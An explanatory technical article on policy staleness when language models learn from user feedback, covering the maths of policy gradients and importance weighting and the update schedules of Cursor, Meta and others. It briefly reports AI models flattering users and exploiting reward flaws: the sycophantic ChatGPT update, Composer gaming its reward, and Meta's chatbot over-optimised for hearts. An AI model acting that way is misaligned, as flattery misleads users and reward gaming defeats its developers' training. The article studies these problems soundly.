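# Policy staleness when a model learns from user feedback in large, infrequent batches

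## What does it mean for feedback to come from an outdated policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from users of a deployed model, training runs in a loop. The developer serves the model, records how users react to its responses, updates the model's parameters based on those reactions, and serves the updated version to collect new reactions. Policy staleness occurs when the model being updated differs from the version that produced the responses users reacted to.

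*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a loop for Composer, Cursor's commercial coding assistant. Software on the user's side records interactions, and a data pipeline distils billions of tokens (word fragments) from them into reward signals. The trainer then calculates an update to all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours. Other developers take months, and a longer interval gives the feedback more ways to become stale.

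### The policy gradient and its condition

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. An episode, in the simplest case, is one prompt, one response and the feedback on it; for an agent that calls tools it may run over many steps. The reward is the number that the training system assigns to the episode. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an easy example from a model that suggests code edits: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept with probability a, showing the suggestion earns 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25 on average, so a reward-maximising policy shows only suggestions with a better than one-in-four chance. (The reward in the actual product is more complicated.)

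Training tries to raise the expected reward J(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. For a prompt x,

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x; θ) · r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π is the policy's probability for a response and r its reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ. Differentiating, with the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, gives the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x; θ) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ).

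The expression is an average over every response the language model might give, weighted by how likely the current policy is to give each one. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the trainer samples some from the current policy, multiplies each one's reward by ∇ log π (the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely), and averages the results. This average doesn't need to be weighted by π because the policy already produces likely responses more often.

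The shortcut fails when the samples come from an older policy, because they occur at that policy's rates. Suppose an old version gave one kind of answer 1% of the time and the current version gives it 10% of the time. Ten thousand stored episodes contain about 100 such answers, while the current policy would have produced about 1,000, so the plain average gives them a tenth of their proper weight. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that the method "only works if the actions are sampled from the policy being optimized". Training that meets this condition is called on-policy, and training on responses from a different policy is called off-policy. Importance weights can undo part of the distortion by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

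Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch, from each reward. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The result estimates the advantage, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching course on reinforcement learning, defines as how much better or worse an action is than others on average, relative to the current policy. A stored advantage can therefore become outdated as the policy changes. A response that beat the average of a weak old policy may be ordinary for its improved successor. The update is new θ = old θ + η · g, where g is the estimated gradient and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

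### A large batch is not stale by itself

It is tempting to assume that feedback from a hundred thousand conversations, gathered over three months, must be off-policy. It need not be. If the developer served the same model for the whole three months, and the trainer uses the whole batch for one gradient step on that model, then every response came from exactly the policy whose gradient the trainer is estimating. The batch is on-policy at that step. More episodes make the estimate less noisy, and neither their number nor their age in days alters which policy produced them. (Users' needs may change over three months, but that is a different problem.)

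Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the objective in Composer's loop is noisy and needs large batches to make progress, yet they describe their data as fully or almost fully on-policy. In *FlashREINFORCE*, a method for training language-model agents, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish freshness from staleness. They call a batch fresh if no update has used any of it, and its contents stale if older snapshots of the model generated them, so feedback can be both fresh and stale.

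The on-policy guarantee covers only the first step on a batch. OpenAI warns in its chapter that the loss a trainer computes on a batch has the right gradient only at the parameters that generated the batch. After the first step, the loss no longer tracks the policy's performance, and continuing to lower it on the same data usually ruins the policy. Hu and colleagues therefore take one step on each batch and then discard the batch.

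### Four routes to staleness

Feedback becomes stale when a trainer takes several steps on one batch, when a single step moves the policy far from the one that generated the data, when training continues while users are still talking to an old model, or when feedback arrives late. These causes often occur together.

An experiment in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) isolates the effect of taking several optimiser steps on one batch of answers. A frozen model answers 32N prompts, with N up to 128. The trainer splits the answers into N minibatches of 32 prompts and takes one step on each. The first minibatch is on-policy, and the last is N − 1 updates old by the time the trainer reaches it. The data become outdated even though the trainer never uses an episode twice, because each step moves the policy away from the model that produced the answers.

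A single oversized step causes harm in a different way, because data that were on-policy when the step began no longer match the policy when it ends. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, compare two ordinary gradient steps, each on n examples at learning rate α, with one step on all 2n examples at rate 2α. The two procedures differ only in whether the gradient for the second half of the data is computed at the old parameters or at the parameters after the first step. When batches are small, this hardly matters, since the two sets of parameters differ mostly by noise. The single step approximates the two smaller ones well up to a critical batch size, roughly where the signal in the gradient equals the noise. Beyond that size, or when someone combines dozens of steps into one, the policy moves far in directions that were correct only at the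 starting point.

In asynchronous systems, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses normally come from an older version of the model. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. (GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.) The behaviour policy is the version that produced the responses, and the learner policy is the version the trainer is updating. The synchronisation interval S is the number of learner updates between replacements of the generating model. Policy lag is the number of updates by which the behaviour policy trails the learner policy. If the system replaces the generating model every S updates and has no other delays, the lag rises from 0 to S − 1 and then returns to 0, averaging (S − 1)/2.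 The average lag is therefore 7.5 updates at S = 16 and 0 at S = 1.

Late feedback adds lag even if the newest model always answers. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a response's lag into the part that builds up before the response is complete and the part that builds up while it waits for the trainer. If version 10 writes a whole answer, the trainer has reached version 12 when the answer is complete, and training on it begins at version 15, the lag is 2 + 3 = 5 versions. The study concerns automatically scored mathematics, but a user who takes two days to give feedback lengthens the wait in the same way.

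Lag counts the updates between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained, while staleness measures how much the two policies differ. Song and colleagues stress that this difference also depends on the learning rate and on whether successive updates point the same way. Eight tiny updates that partly cancel can change the policy far less than one large update. Even at a lag of zero, the two policies may not match exactly. Hu and colleagues note that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model may compute slightly different probabilities, so they store the probability during generation instead of recomputing it later.

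### Two gaps, not one

Each of these routes opens or widens the learner gap, which is the distance between the behaviour policy and the learner policy. A rarely updated system also has a deployment gap, which is the distance between the behaviour policy and the model that a frequently updated system would have been serving by then.

The distinction has a precedent in the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose outputs change the data they later receive. The standard example is a traffic forecast that predicts a quick trip, which draws more drivers onto the road and slows it down. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, observe that updating a model's parameters doesn't shift the distribution of incoming data until the updated model is deployed. They therefore distinguish greedy deploy, which puts a new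 model into service after every update, from lazy deploy, which makes many updates on data gathered under one deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the two as schedules for collecting data. The effect is more direct with a chatbot than with a traffic forecast because the model writes the responses that users rate, so a new deployment changes the data even if users' tastes stay the same.

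A sample count doesn't show how often the data-collecting policy changes, so *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) proposes counting those changes separately. By that measure, SAC, an algorithm known for needing relatively few samples, went through half a million to a million deployments on standard simulated control tasks.

An example with 100,000 feedback episodes shows how the gaps can differ. A frequent-update run takes one gradient step after every 1,000 episodes and then serves the updated model. A batched run serves a single model for all 100,000 episodes and trains afterwards.

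| Run | Learner gap, in updates | Deployment gap, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent-update run, 100 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Batched run, one step on all episodes | 0 | 0 to 99 |
| Batched run, 100 steps of 1,000 episodes | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 |

The middle row is easy to overlook because its data are on-policy by every definition above, so a check for off-policy training would find nothing wrong. But its last thousand episodes came from a model 99 updates behind the one users would have been talking to in the frequent-update run. The record lacks the responses the intermediate models would have given, and people's reactions to them, except where the original model happened to give the same responses. In the bottom row the two ranges agree, but they measure distances to different models, because the learner made its 99 updates on old data while the frequent-update run used new data for each of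 its 99.

A laboratory study that compresses months of deployment into a few updates has both gaps. Suppose researchers want to know how a model would behave after six months of daily updates, about 180 in all, but can run only six rounds of data collection. Each round then has to represent thirty updates. During a round, a frozen model produces a month's worth of episodes, so the deployment gap grows to 29 updates before training starts. The researchers then need to move the model about as far as thirty updates would have. They can take many steps on the frozen data or one very large step, but either way the policy leaves the region that the data came from. One step of ordinary size would avoid this, but it would move the model perhaps a thirtieth as far, too little to represent a month of deployment. Errors also carry over, since each round starts from where the previous one ended.

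### A model that sometimes flatters

Flattery is a good test case because user feedback has already been linked to it. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model made it noticeably sycophantic (prone to flatter and agree). OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that this and other changes may together have caused the sycophancy.

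It is reasonable to assume that users reward mild flattery, but doubtful that they reward the blatant kind. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and expressed more trust in the model that gave them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that an "objective" assistant earned lower mean satisfaction than an ordinary baseline assistant (3.76 against 4.41), but the baseline also scored higher than every other version tested, including the openly sycophantic ones. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived warmth peaked at affirming answers that kept some balance, then in most conditions fell once the answers became plainly sycophantic.

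The example includes only the mild kind. The model answers every prompt with either a flattering answer, with probability p, or an accurate one, with probability 1 − p. One parameter θ controls p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7. At the start p = 1%, so θ is about −4.6. Users reward flattering answers more than accurate ones by a fixed average amount, and their tastes and prompts never change. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with three possible answers to show that plain policy-gradient training can settle on an inferior answer when the data come from an unsuitable behaviour policy.

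In the batched run, users talk to the 1% model for all 100,000 episodes and see roughly 1,000 flattering answers and 99,000 accurate ones. In the frequent-update run, the first thousand episodes contain about ten flattering answers. The trainer adjusts θ on those episodes, and the next thousand come from the adjusted model. The total number of flattering answers users see then depends on how fast p rises, which in turn depends on how many flattering answers they have already seen.

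## How often are models that learn from users actually updated?

Published update schedules range from under two hours to several months. Cursor describes the fast end in the most detail. It updates its two models, Tab and Composer, in separate loops.

### Cursor's two loops

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor deploys a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), records which suggestions users accept or reject, computes a policy-gradient update from those reactions, and deploys the updated model to repeat the cycle. When Jackson and colleagues described this process in 2025, deploying a checkpoint and collecting enough data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

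At that traffic, 25 to 33 million requests arrive during one cycle. This is an upper limit on the batch size, because Tab often shows no suggestion. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of episodes per update. The loop produced a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. This also changes the feedback, because users would have kept rejecting suggestions from the old model that the new one no longer makes.

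Composer works on longer tasks, editing files and running commands. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data-science tutorial site, Cursor's account of its loop dates from March 2026, and the reward signals include whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Each new checkpoint is regression-tested on benchmarks including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The five-hour cycle allows at most four or five new checkpoints a day, and fewer if some fail the tests.

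Users keep talking to the old checkpoint while Cursor trains and tests the new one. If Cursor saves those conversations for the next update, they will come from a checkpoint one update behind the model being trained. This lag may be why Jackson and colleagues say their data may be only "almost-fully on-policy".

In A/B tests (which give different users different versions), the loop improved Composer 1.5 modestly. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The loop seems to work, but we can't tell from these results whether a weekly loop on the same data would have worked as well.

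### Why Cursor keeps the cycle short

Composer's objective is noisy, so training already needs large batches, and Jackson and colleagues argue that off-policy training would add to the difficulty. It would also make the trainer more likely to over-optimise a behaviour, pushing it past the point where more of it improves the objective.

This is Cursor's explanation of its own design, and the company didn't publish a controlled comparison with the same loop run at a longer interval. The argument is plausible because a gradient computed from old data is reliable only near the policy that produced the data. But short cycles didn't stop Composer from exploiting flaws in its reward function, so fresh data are at best a partial protection against over-optimisation.

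Large batches and short cycles normally pull against each other. If an update needs n scored episodes, a product receives λ requests an hour, and a share q of them yields usable feedback, the time between updates is roughly

interval ≈ n / (λq) + d + c,

where d is the wait for users to react and c is the time for training, testing and rollout. Suppose n is 100,000 and one request in ten yields feedback. A product with 10,000 requests a day would need 100 days to fill the batch, while Tab would need under four minutes. Tab's interval therefore depends mostly on c, and the small product's almost entirely on traffic.

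RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Tab's method. Its modified code editor reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so d is tiny. But the developers didn't have enough real users to train on, so they used 3,000 code samples and had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10.

### Slower releases on top of fast updates

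Jackson and colleagues claim in their post on Tab that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new named model only every few months. They offer no survey to support this, and their claim deserves some caution because they compete with these providers.

Cursor also releases named versions of Composer. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (offthegridxp, 2026) dates the original to October 2025 and version 1.5 to February 2026. Version 2 followed in March, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports version 2.5 in May. Composer's users therefore see small changes within days and larger ones every one to four months.

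The claim of nearly on-policy data applies only to the live loop, and the data for the larger changes are less fresh. The main reinforcement learning run for Composer 2 used simulated coding sessions. Cursor calls this run "highly asynchronous" and limits policy lag by quickly sending new weights to the machines that generate responses. The weights can arrive mid-response, so the end of a long response can come from a newer policy than its beginning.

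Two systems with the same update interval can accumulate very different amounts of change, depending on whether each named release is trained from the previous one or from the original base model. Composer 2 and 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot. Version 2.5 would have inherited the weight changes that live feedback made to version 2, including any drift, if its training continued from version 2, but not if it started again from Kimi K2.5.

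### Weekly rounds with paid raters

The best-known precedent for regular updates used feedback from crowdworkers, not ordinary users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its assistant about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the current models and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers trained a preference model to predict those choices, used its scores as the reward for training a new assistant, and then had the crowdworkers talk to that assistant. Later rounds supplied more high-quality responses, which the earlier models had rarely produced, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants.

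Meta's Llama 2 followed a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets and kept them in the training mix throughout, so the model still trained on a lot of old feedback despite the weekly updates.

Other researchers used bigger rounds. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked an agent to build towers. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes from their first agent, trained a successor, collected another 66,000 from that one, and trained a second successor. Both successors started from the same pretrained weights and learned from all the feedback collected so far. Bai and colleagues also train a new policy in each round. Behaviour can still drift this way, but the drift builds up in the dataset instead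 of the weights.

With a preference model, the scorer becomes outdated rather than the responses. The trainer can sample new responses from the current policy at every step, even if the human judgements are months old, but the preference model that scores them learned from people's reactions to earlier models. Bai and colleagues tested how far a fixed preference model can be trusted by training two on separate halves of their data, then optimising a policy against one and checking it with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other.

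### Live products with undisclosed intervals

Meta has applied this approach to feedback from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, called a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. The reward model's training set had a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. If those 100,000 hearts were all distinct, users must have received roughly 100 million messages.

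The policy then trained for about 10,000 steps on batches of 128, which took one to two days on 256 high-end GPUs. Han and colleagues don't report how often Meta collects new reactions or deploys a retrained model, but the training time alone rules out a cycle of a few hours with that set-up.

A reward model trained on old user reactions can predict new ones accurately for months, but still fail once a chatbot is trained to maximise its score. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, but Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly for hearts. When Han and colleagues did so, the most strongly optimised version got 28% more hearts from users but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much optimisation also led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

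Tencent's code-completion tool learns from users without reinforcement learning. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) record the code a user finally leaves in place and train the model to write it directly. Because the model imitates the user's code instead of learning from its own samples, the data don't have to come from the current policy, as they would for a policy gradient. The model's suggestions may still influence what users write, so an old model can affect the data.

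Over 10,000 people a day used the tool inside Tencent Cloud, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. The main training set was fixed at 50,000 samples, and the paper gives no update interval. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, but the team was also improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data, so the rise can't be credited to repeated updates alone.

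### Fast and slow loops with simulated users

Research prototypes from 2026 have tried much smaller batches. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that starts a training step after every 16 samples. A separate model uses the user's next message as feedback to score the previous response, while the assistant continues to answer. Other conversations may trigger several updates before a slow user replies.

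The test users were language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. An assistant shared by all three took about ten sessions on average to learn their preferences. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high in this experiment as in their experiments with larger batches, so a small batch doesn't guarantee a small change to the policy.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a slower schedule because replacing the weights briefly interrupts the service. Its assistant trains only when it has enough data and the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. The paper expects weight updates to lag by "days or longer". In the meantime, another model turns failures into written instructions, such as a reminder to make a backup before changing a file, and adds them to the assistant's prompt immediately.

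The served policy can therefore change while the weights stay the same. Xia and colleagues label each episode with the version of the instructions in use and discard older episodes when the instructions change. Counting parameter updates would miss this source of staleness. Their evaluation covered 44 simulated workdays and involved no real users.

Other laboratory loops have only a few rounds. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model play text games, trained it for 20 or 100 steps on 1,280 or 6,400 games, and then had the new version play. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a model received two updates, the first from existing logs and the second from simulated feedback on its own responses. Both studies found gains from one round to the next, but they ran far fewer updates than a fast commercial loop does.

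Over six months, a model would be updated up to 876 times on Composer's five-hour cycle, about 2,200 to 2,900 times on Tab's cycle, and 26 times on a weekly cycle. If an experiment represented those six months with six updates, each update would have to cover up to 146 Composer cycles, but only about four weekly ones.

The table lists the main systems. Its last column is partly inferred from their designs, because no developer of the live products has published a measured distribution of policy lag. Other companies may train on live feedback without describing their schedules.

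| System | Feedback signal | Update interval | Likely source of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours; batch size undisclosed | Rollout and data collection |
| Cursor Composer, live loop | Kept edits, dissatisfied follow-ups | As little as 5 hours; billions of tokens per cycle, number of episodes undisclosed | Training, regression tests, late reactions |
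| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Crowdworkers' choices between two responses | About a week | Preference model trained on reactions to earlier assistants |
| Meta AI experiments | Love Reactions | Undisclosed; 1–2 days of training per version | Sparse feedback, ageing reward model |
| Tencent's Echo | Code the user finally keeps | Undisclosed; 50,000 samples in the main training set | Data extraction and filtering |
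| OpenClaw-RL, simulated users | User's next message | Every 16 samples | Late replies, scoring during training |
| MetaClaw, simulated workdays | Automatic scores of completed tasks | Days or longer | Waiting for enough data and an idle user |

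## Can old feedback be reweighted to fit the current model?

A trainer can still use feedback on an older model's responses by applying importance weights, which count a response for more if the current model is more likely to give it than the old model was, and for less if it is less likely. This correction is exact on average, but it can be far off on any one batch, and the error grows as the two models become more different.

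### Deriving the weight

Call the behaviour policy μ and the learner policy π. The policy gradient is a sum over all possible responses in which π multiplies each term. Multiplying and dividing every term by μ leaves the sum unchanged:

∇J(θ) = Σ μ(y | x) · [π(y | x; θ) / μ(y | x)] · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ).

The sum is now an average over responses from μ, which the developer has logged. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w. The trainer multiplies each response's usual contribution by w and takes a plain average. Li and Liu (2025) use the same steps to show that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many batches. In the earlier example, where one kind of answer went from 1% to 10%, each of the 100 stored answers of that kind gets a weight of 10, so together they count as the 1,000 that the current policy would have produced.

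Dividing by μ only makes sense where μ isn't zero, so the old policy must give some probability to everything the new one might do (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*). A language model formally meets this condition because it gives every possible token some probability, unless the serving software cuts off the unlikely ones. But some outputs can still be so unlikely under the old policy that the log contains no examples of them.

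*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), a guide to an open-source training library, warns that the trainer must treat the weight w as a fixed multiplier, even though w depends on θ. If the software differentiates w along with the log-probability, the update follows a different objective.

### Whole answers or single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight of a whole response is also a product, with one ratio for each token:

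w(x, y) = Π π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A product of many numbers close to 1 can be far from 1. If the current policy makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. In Li's example, the ratio is 1.1 per token, so a 10-token answer gets a weight of about 2.6 and a 100-token answer about 13,780. A trainer that discards answers above a cutoff between those two weights would keep the short answer and drop the long one, even though the policy changed by the same amount per token.

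In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below it, so they partly cancel, but the spread of their product still grows with length. Li and Liu find that the variance of sequence-level weighting can grow like (1 + χ²)^T, where T is the number of tokens and χ² is the largest variance of a single token's ratio. If ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, χ² is 0.01 and the factor for 500 tokens is again about 145. If they typically differ by 1%, the factor is only about 1.05. Reweighting can therefore correct for small differences between policies, but moderate differences can make the results too noisy to use for long answers.

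The alternative is to give each token its own weight. These weights aren't multiplied together across the answer, but they correct only for the choice of each token. The text before it still occurs at the old policy's rate. Suppose every flattering answer opens with the same word of praise, and the old and new models continue in the same way after that word. If the new model opens with praise 16 times as often, sequence-level weighting counts the whole answer 16 times. Token-level weighting counts the opening word 16 times and everything after it once, so training treats the rest of the answer as if flattery were still rare. Li says this bias can grow with the square of the answer's length. He recommends token-level weights when the policies are close and sequence-level weights when they aren't.

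### How much is the old batch worth?

Uneven weights make an average noisier, because a few samples decide the result. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this as a number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With N equal weights the ESS is N, and if one weight dwarfs the rest it is close to 1.

A typical batch of 1,000 episodes from the model that flatters 1% of the time has ten flattering answers and 990 accurate ones. If training has since raised θ by about 3, the learner now flatters 16.4% of the time. Each flattering answer then gets a weight of 0.164/0.01 = 16.4, and each accurate one gets 0.836/0.99, or about 0.84. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,400, so the ESS is 1,000,000/3,400, or roughly 300, which means the batch has lost about 70% of its precision.

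Even 300 overstates the evidence on how users react to flattery, since all of it comes from ten answers. About one batch in seven will contain either five or fewer flattering answers or fifteen or more, and the weighted count will then be off by at least 50%. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the link between ESS and gradient noise holds when a sample's weight has little to do with its gradient, but in this example both depend entirely on whether the answer flatters.

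A bigger batch helps for a while. With all 100,000 episodes of the batched run, the ESS is about 29,500 at 16.4% flattery, which is plenty. But if the learner reaches 90% flattery, it falls to about 1,230. The old batch is then worth little more than one of the 1,000-episode batches that the frequent-update run collects before each step.

### Trading noise for bias

Trainers often limit the weights to keep a few responses from dominating. Truncation replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. Masking gives a response zero weight if its ratio falls outside the allowed range. Both methods reduce the variance but bias the estimate, because they shrink or remove large weights that are needed to make the average correct in expectation.

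This table applies both methods to the ten flattering and 990 accurate answers:

| Treatment | Weight of a flattering answer | Flattery's share of total weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Full importance weights | 16.4 | 16.4% | 295 |
| Truncation at 8 | 8 | 8.7% | 623 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 982 |
| Masking above 8 | 0 | 0% | 990 |

A high ESS therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is good. With a cap of 2, the ESS is almost back to 1,000, but flattery has only about a seventh of its proper share. The cap systematically undercounts feedback on the behaviours that have grown most, because large weights belong to responses that the learner gives much more often than the old model did. Whether users punish or reward flattery, their feedback reaches the trainer at reduced strength.

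V-trace, an early form of truncation for large-scale training, shows what a cap does to the learning target. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced it for an asynchronous system that learned to play video games. V-trace estimates the expected future reward from each game situation, using ratios capped at a level ρ̄. The system then ends up evaluating a policy somewhere between the old and the new, which chooses each action in proportion to

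min(ρ̄ · μ, π).

With ρ̄ = 1 in the flattery example, the two minimums are 0.01 for flattery and 0.836 for accuracy, so V-trace would evaluate a policy that flatters 1.2% of the time, although the learner flatters 16.4% of the time. A second cap, on the ratios that carry information back to earlier moves, changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, 2019) finds the same trade-off among variance, bias and convergence speed across off-policy methods.

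A biased correction can still be much better than none. Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace on five tasks in a simulated 3D world and found that a cap of 1 worked better than caps of 10 or 100. When they drew half of every batch from stored experience, V-trace had the highest score on four of the five tasks. On one exploration task it scored 250.8, compared with 85.0 without correction.

Reweighting fails when the old and new policies barely overlap. Schmitt and colleagues describe an old policy that nearly always turns left and a new one that nearly always turns right. With weights capped at 1, V-trace estimates the new policy's value as the average of the values of left and right, however much data it has. They propose mixing in fresh experience. In their experiments, learning from stored data alone did badly, but one fresh sample in eight was enough for stable learning. A batched run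 has no fresh experience to mix in until the developer deploys the next model.

### Falling effective sample size as a warning

Huang and colleagues tracked the ESS of language models in asynchronous training. They capped sequence-level weights at 8 because this delayed failure longest among the truncation and masking rules they tried. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model learned competition mathematics from responses up to ten updates old. The ESS, as a share of the batch, declined and then collapsed. The divergence between the generating policy and the learner then rose sharply, and reward and accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. The same sequence occurred with a smaller model on school mathematics. In a conference summary of *Stable Asynchrony*, the researchers call ESS "a reliable leading indicator of training collapse".

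Their remedy has two parts. The first scales the learning rate η to the quality of the batch:

η_eff = η · √(ρ_off / ρ_on),

where ρ_off is the current ESS divided by the batch size, and ρ_on is the same figure measured in on-policy training. If ρ_on is 1, the flattery batch with its ESS of 295 out of 1,000 would get a step about 54% of the normal size. The second part is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. It is an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to w² times the squared length of its gradient, so the responses that would add the most noise count the most. Computing it makes each training step 19% slower.

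With both parts, asynchronous training roughly matched training on fresh data, at a lower cost:

| Task | Largest lag, in updates | Accuracy, fresh data | Accuracy, stale data with the remedy | GPU-hours, fresh against stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 against 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 against 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tool calls | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 against 169 |

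In a stress test, training stayed stable with a lag of up to 128 updates.

The order of events doesn't prove that a low ESS causes the collapse. The fall in ESS may be partly a symptom, because anything that moves the policy too fast will spread the weights and lower the ESS. The success of the remedy is better evidence, although smaller steps can help for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also tried a learning rate ten times lower throughout, which improved stability but slowed learning and reduced accuracy. Their school-mathematics runs used hardware with unusually large numerical errors, so the failures in those runs don't isolate the effect of stale data.

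The remedy protects the model from a noisy estimate by making smaller updates, but there are still only ten flattering answers to learn from. Smaller updates are also a problem for anyone trying to represent months of deployment in a few updates. If a study needs to move its model as far as thirty ordinary updates would, its steps will shrink as the old batch loses value. Huang and colleagues' system also kept replacing the model that generated responses, even at a lag of 128, while a batched run has to wait until the next batch to do so.

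### When the old probabilities are missing

Every weight has an old probability in its denominator, and the trainer can't always get the right one. One reason is the disagreement between the software that generates responses (the inference engine) and the software that updates the model (the training engine). Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, therefore split the importance weight into two factors:

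π_θ / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) · (π_θ / π_old).

Here π_θ is the learner's current probability, μ_old is the probability the inference engine used when it generated the response, and π_old is the probability the training engine would compute from the same old weights. The first factor measures the software mismatch, and the second measures staleness. Guan and colleagues argue that the first factor should stay very close to 1 in both directions, while the second needs the looser, one-sided limit of PPO-style clipping.

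π_old can be hard to compute because the system may have overwritten the weights that produced a response by the time it reaches the trainer. A long response may also span several versions of the weights. The trainer can still compute the product of the two factors from the logged μ_old, but it can't separate the effect of software from the effect of staleness.

Guan and colleagues describe three exact solutions. The system can save a snapshot of each recent version of the model and reload it, run a separate copy of the old model to compute the missing values, or interrupt generation before each update, while the old weights are still in place. With a 30-billion-parameter model, snapshots took about 76 GB of memory and 150 extra seconds.

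Their less resource-intensive approximation replaces π_old with a running average of recent weights. It used 15 GB and took 34 seconds. They tested it on agent tasks with a lag of at most three updates. On a set of simulated delivery tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 30.7% with exact snapshots, 28.5% with the running average, and 25.9% with whatever version of the weights was available. They warn that the running average may be unreliable when the lag is extreme.

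Reweighting is easier when a product's model is rarely updated. If one model served every user for three months, the developer needs to keep only one old copy. The developer also needs the exact prompts, including any hidden instructions, and the sampling settings.

### When the software disagrees with itself

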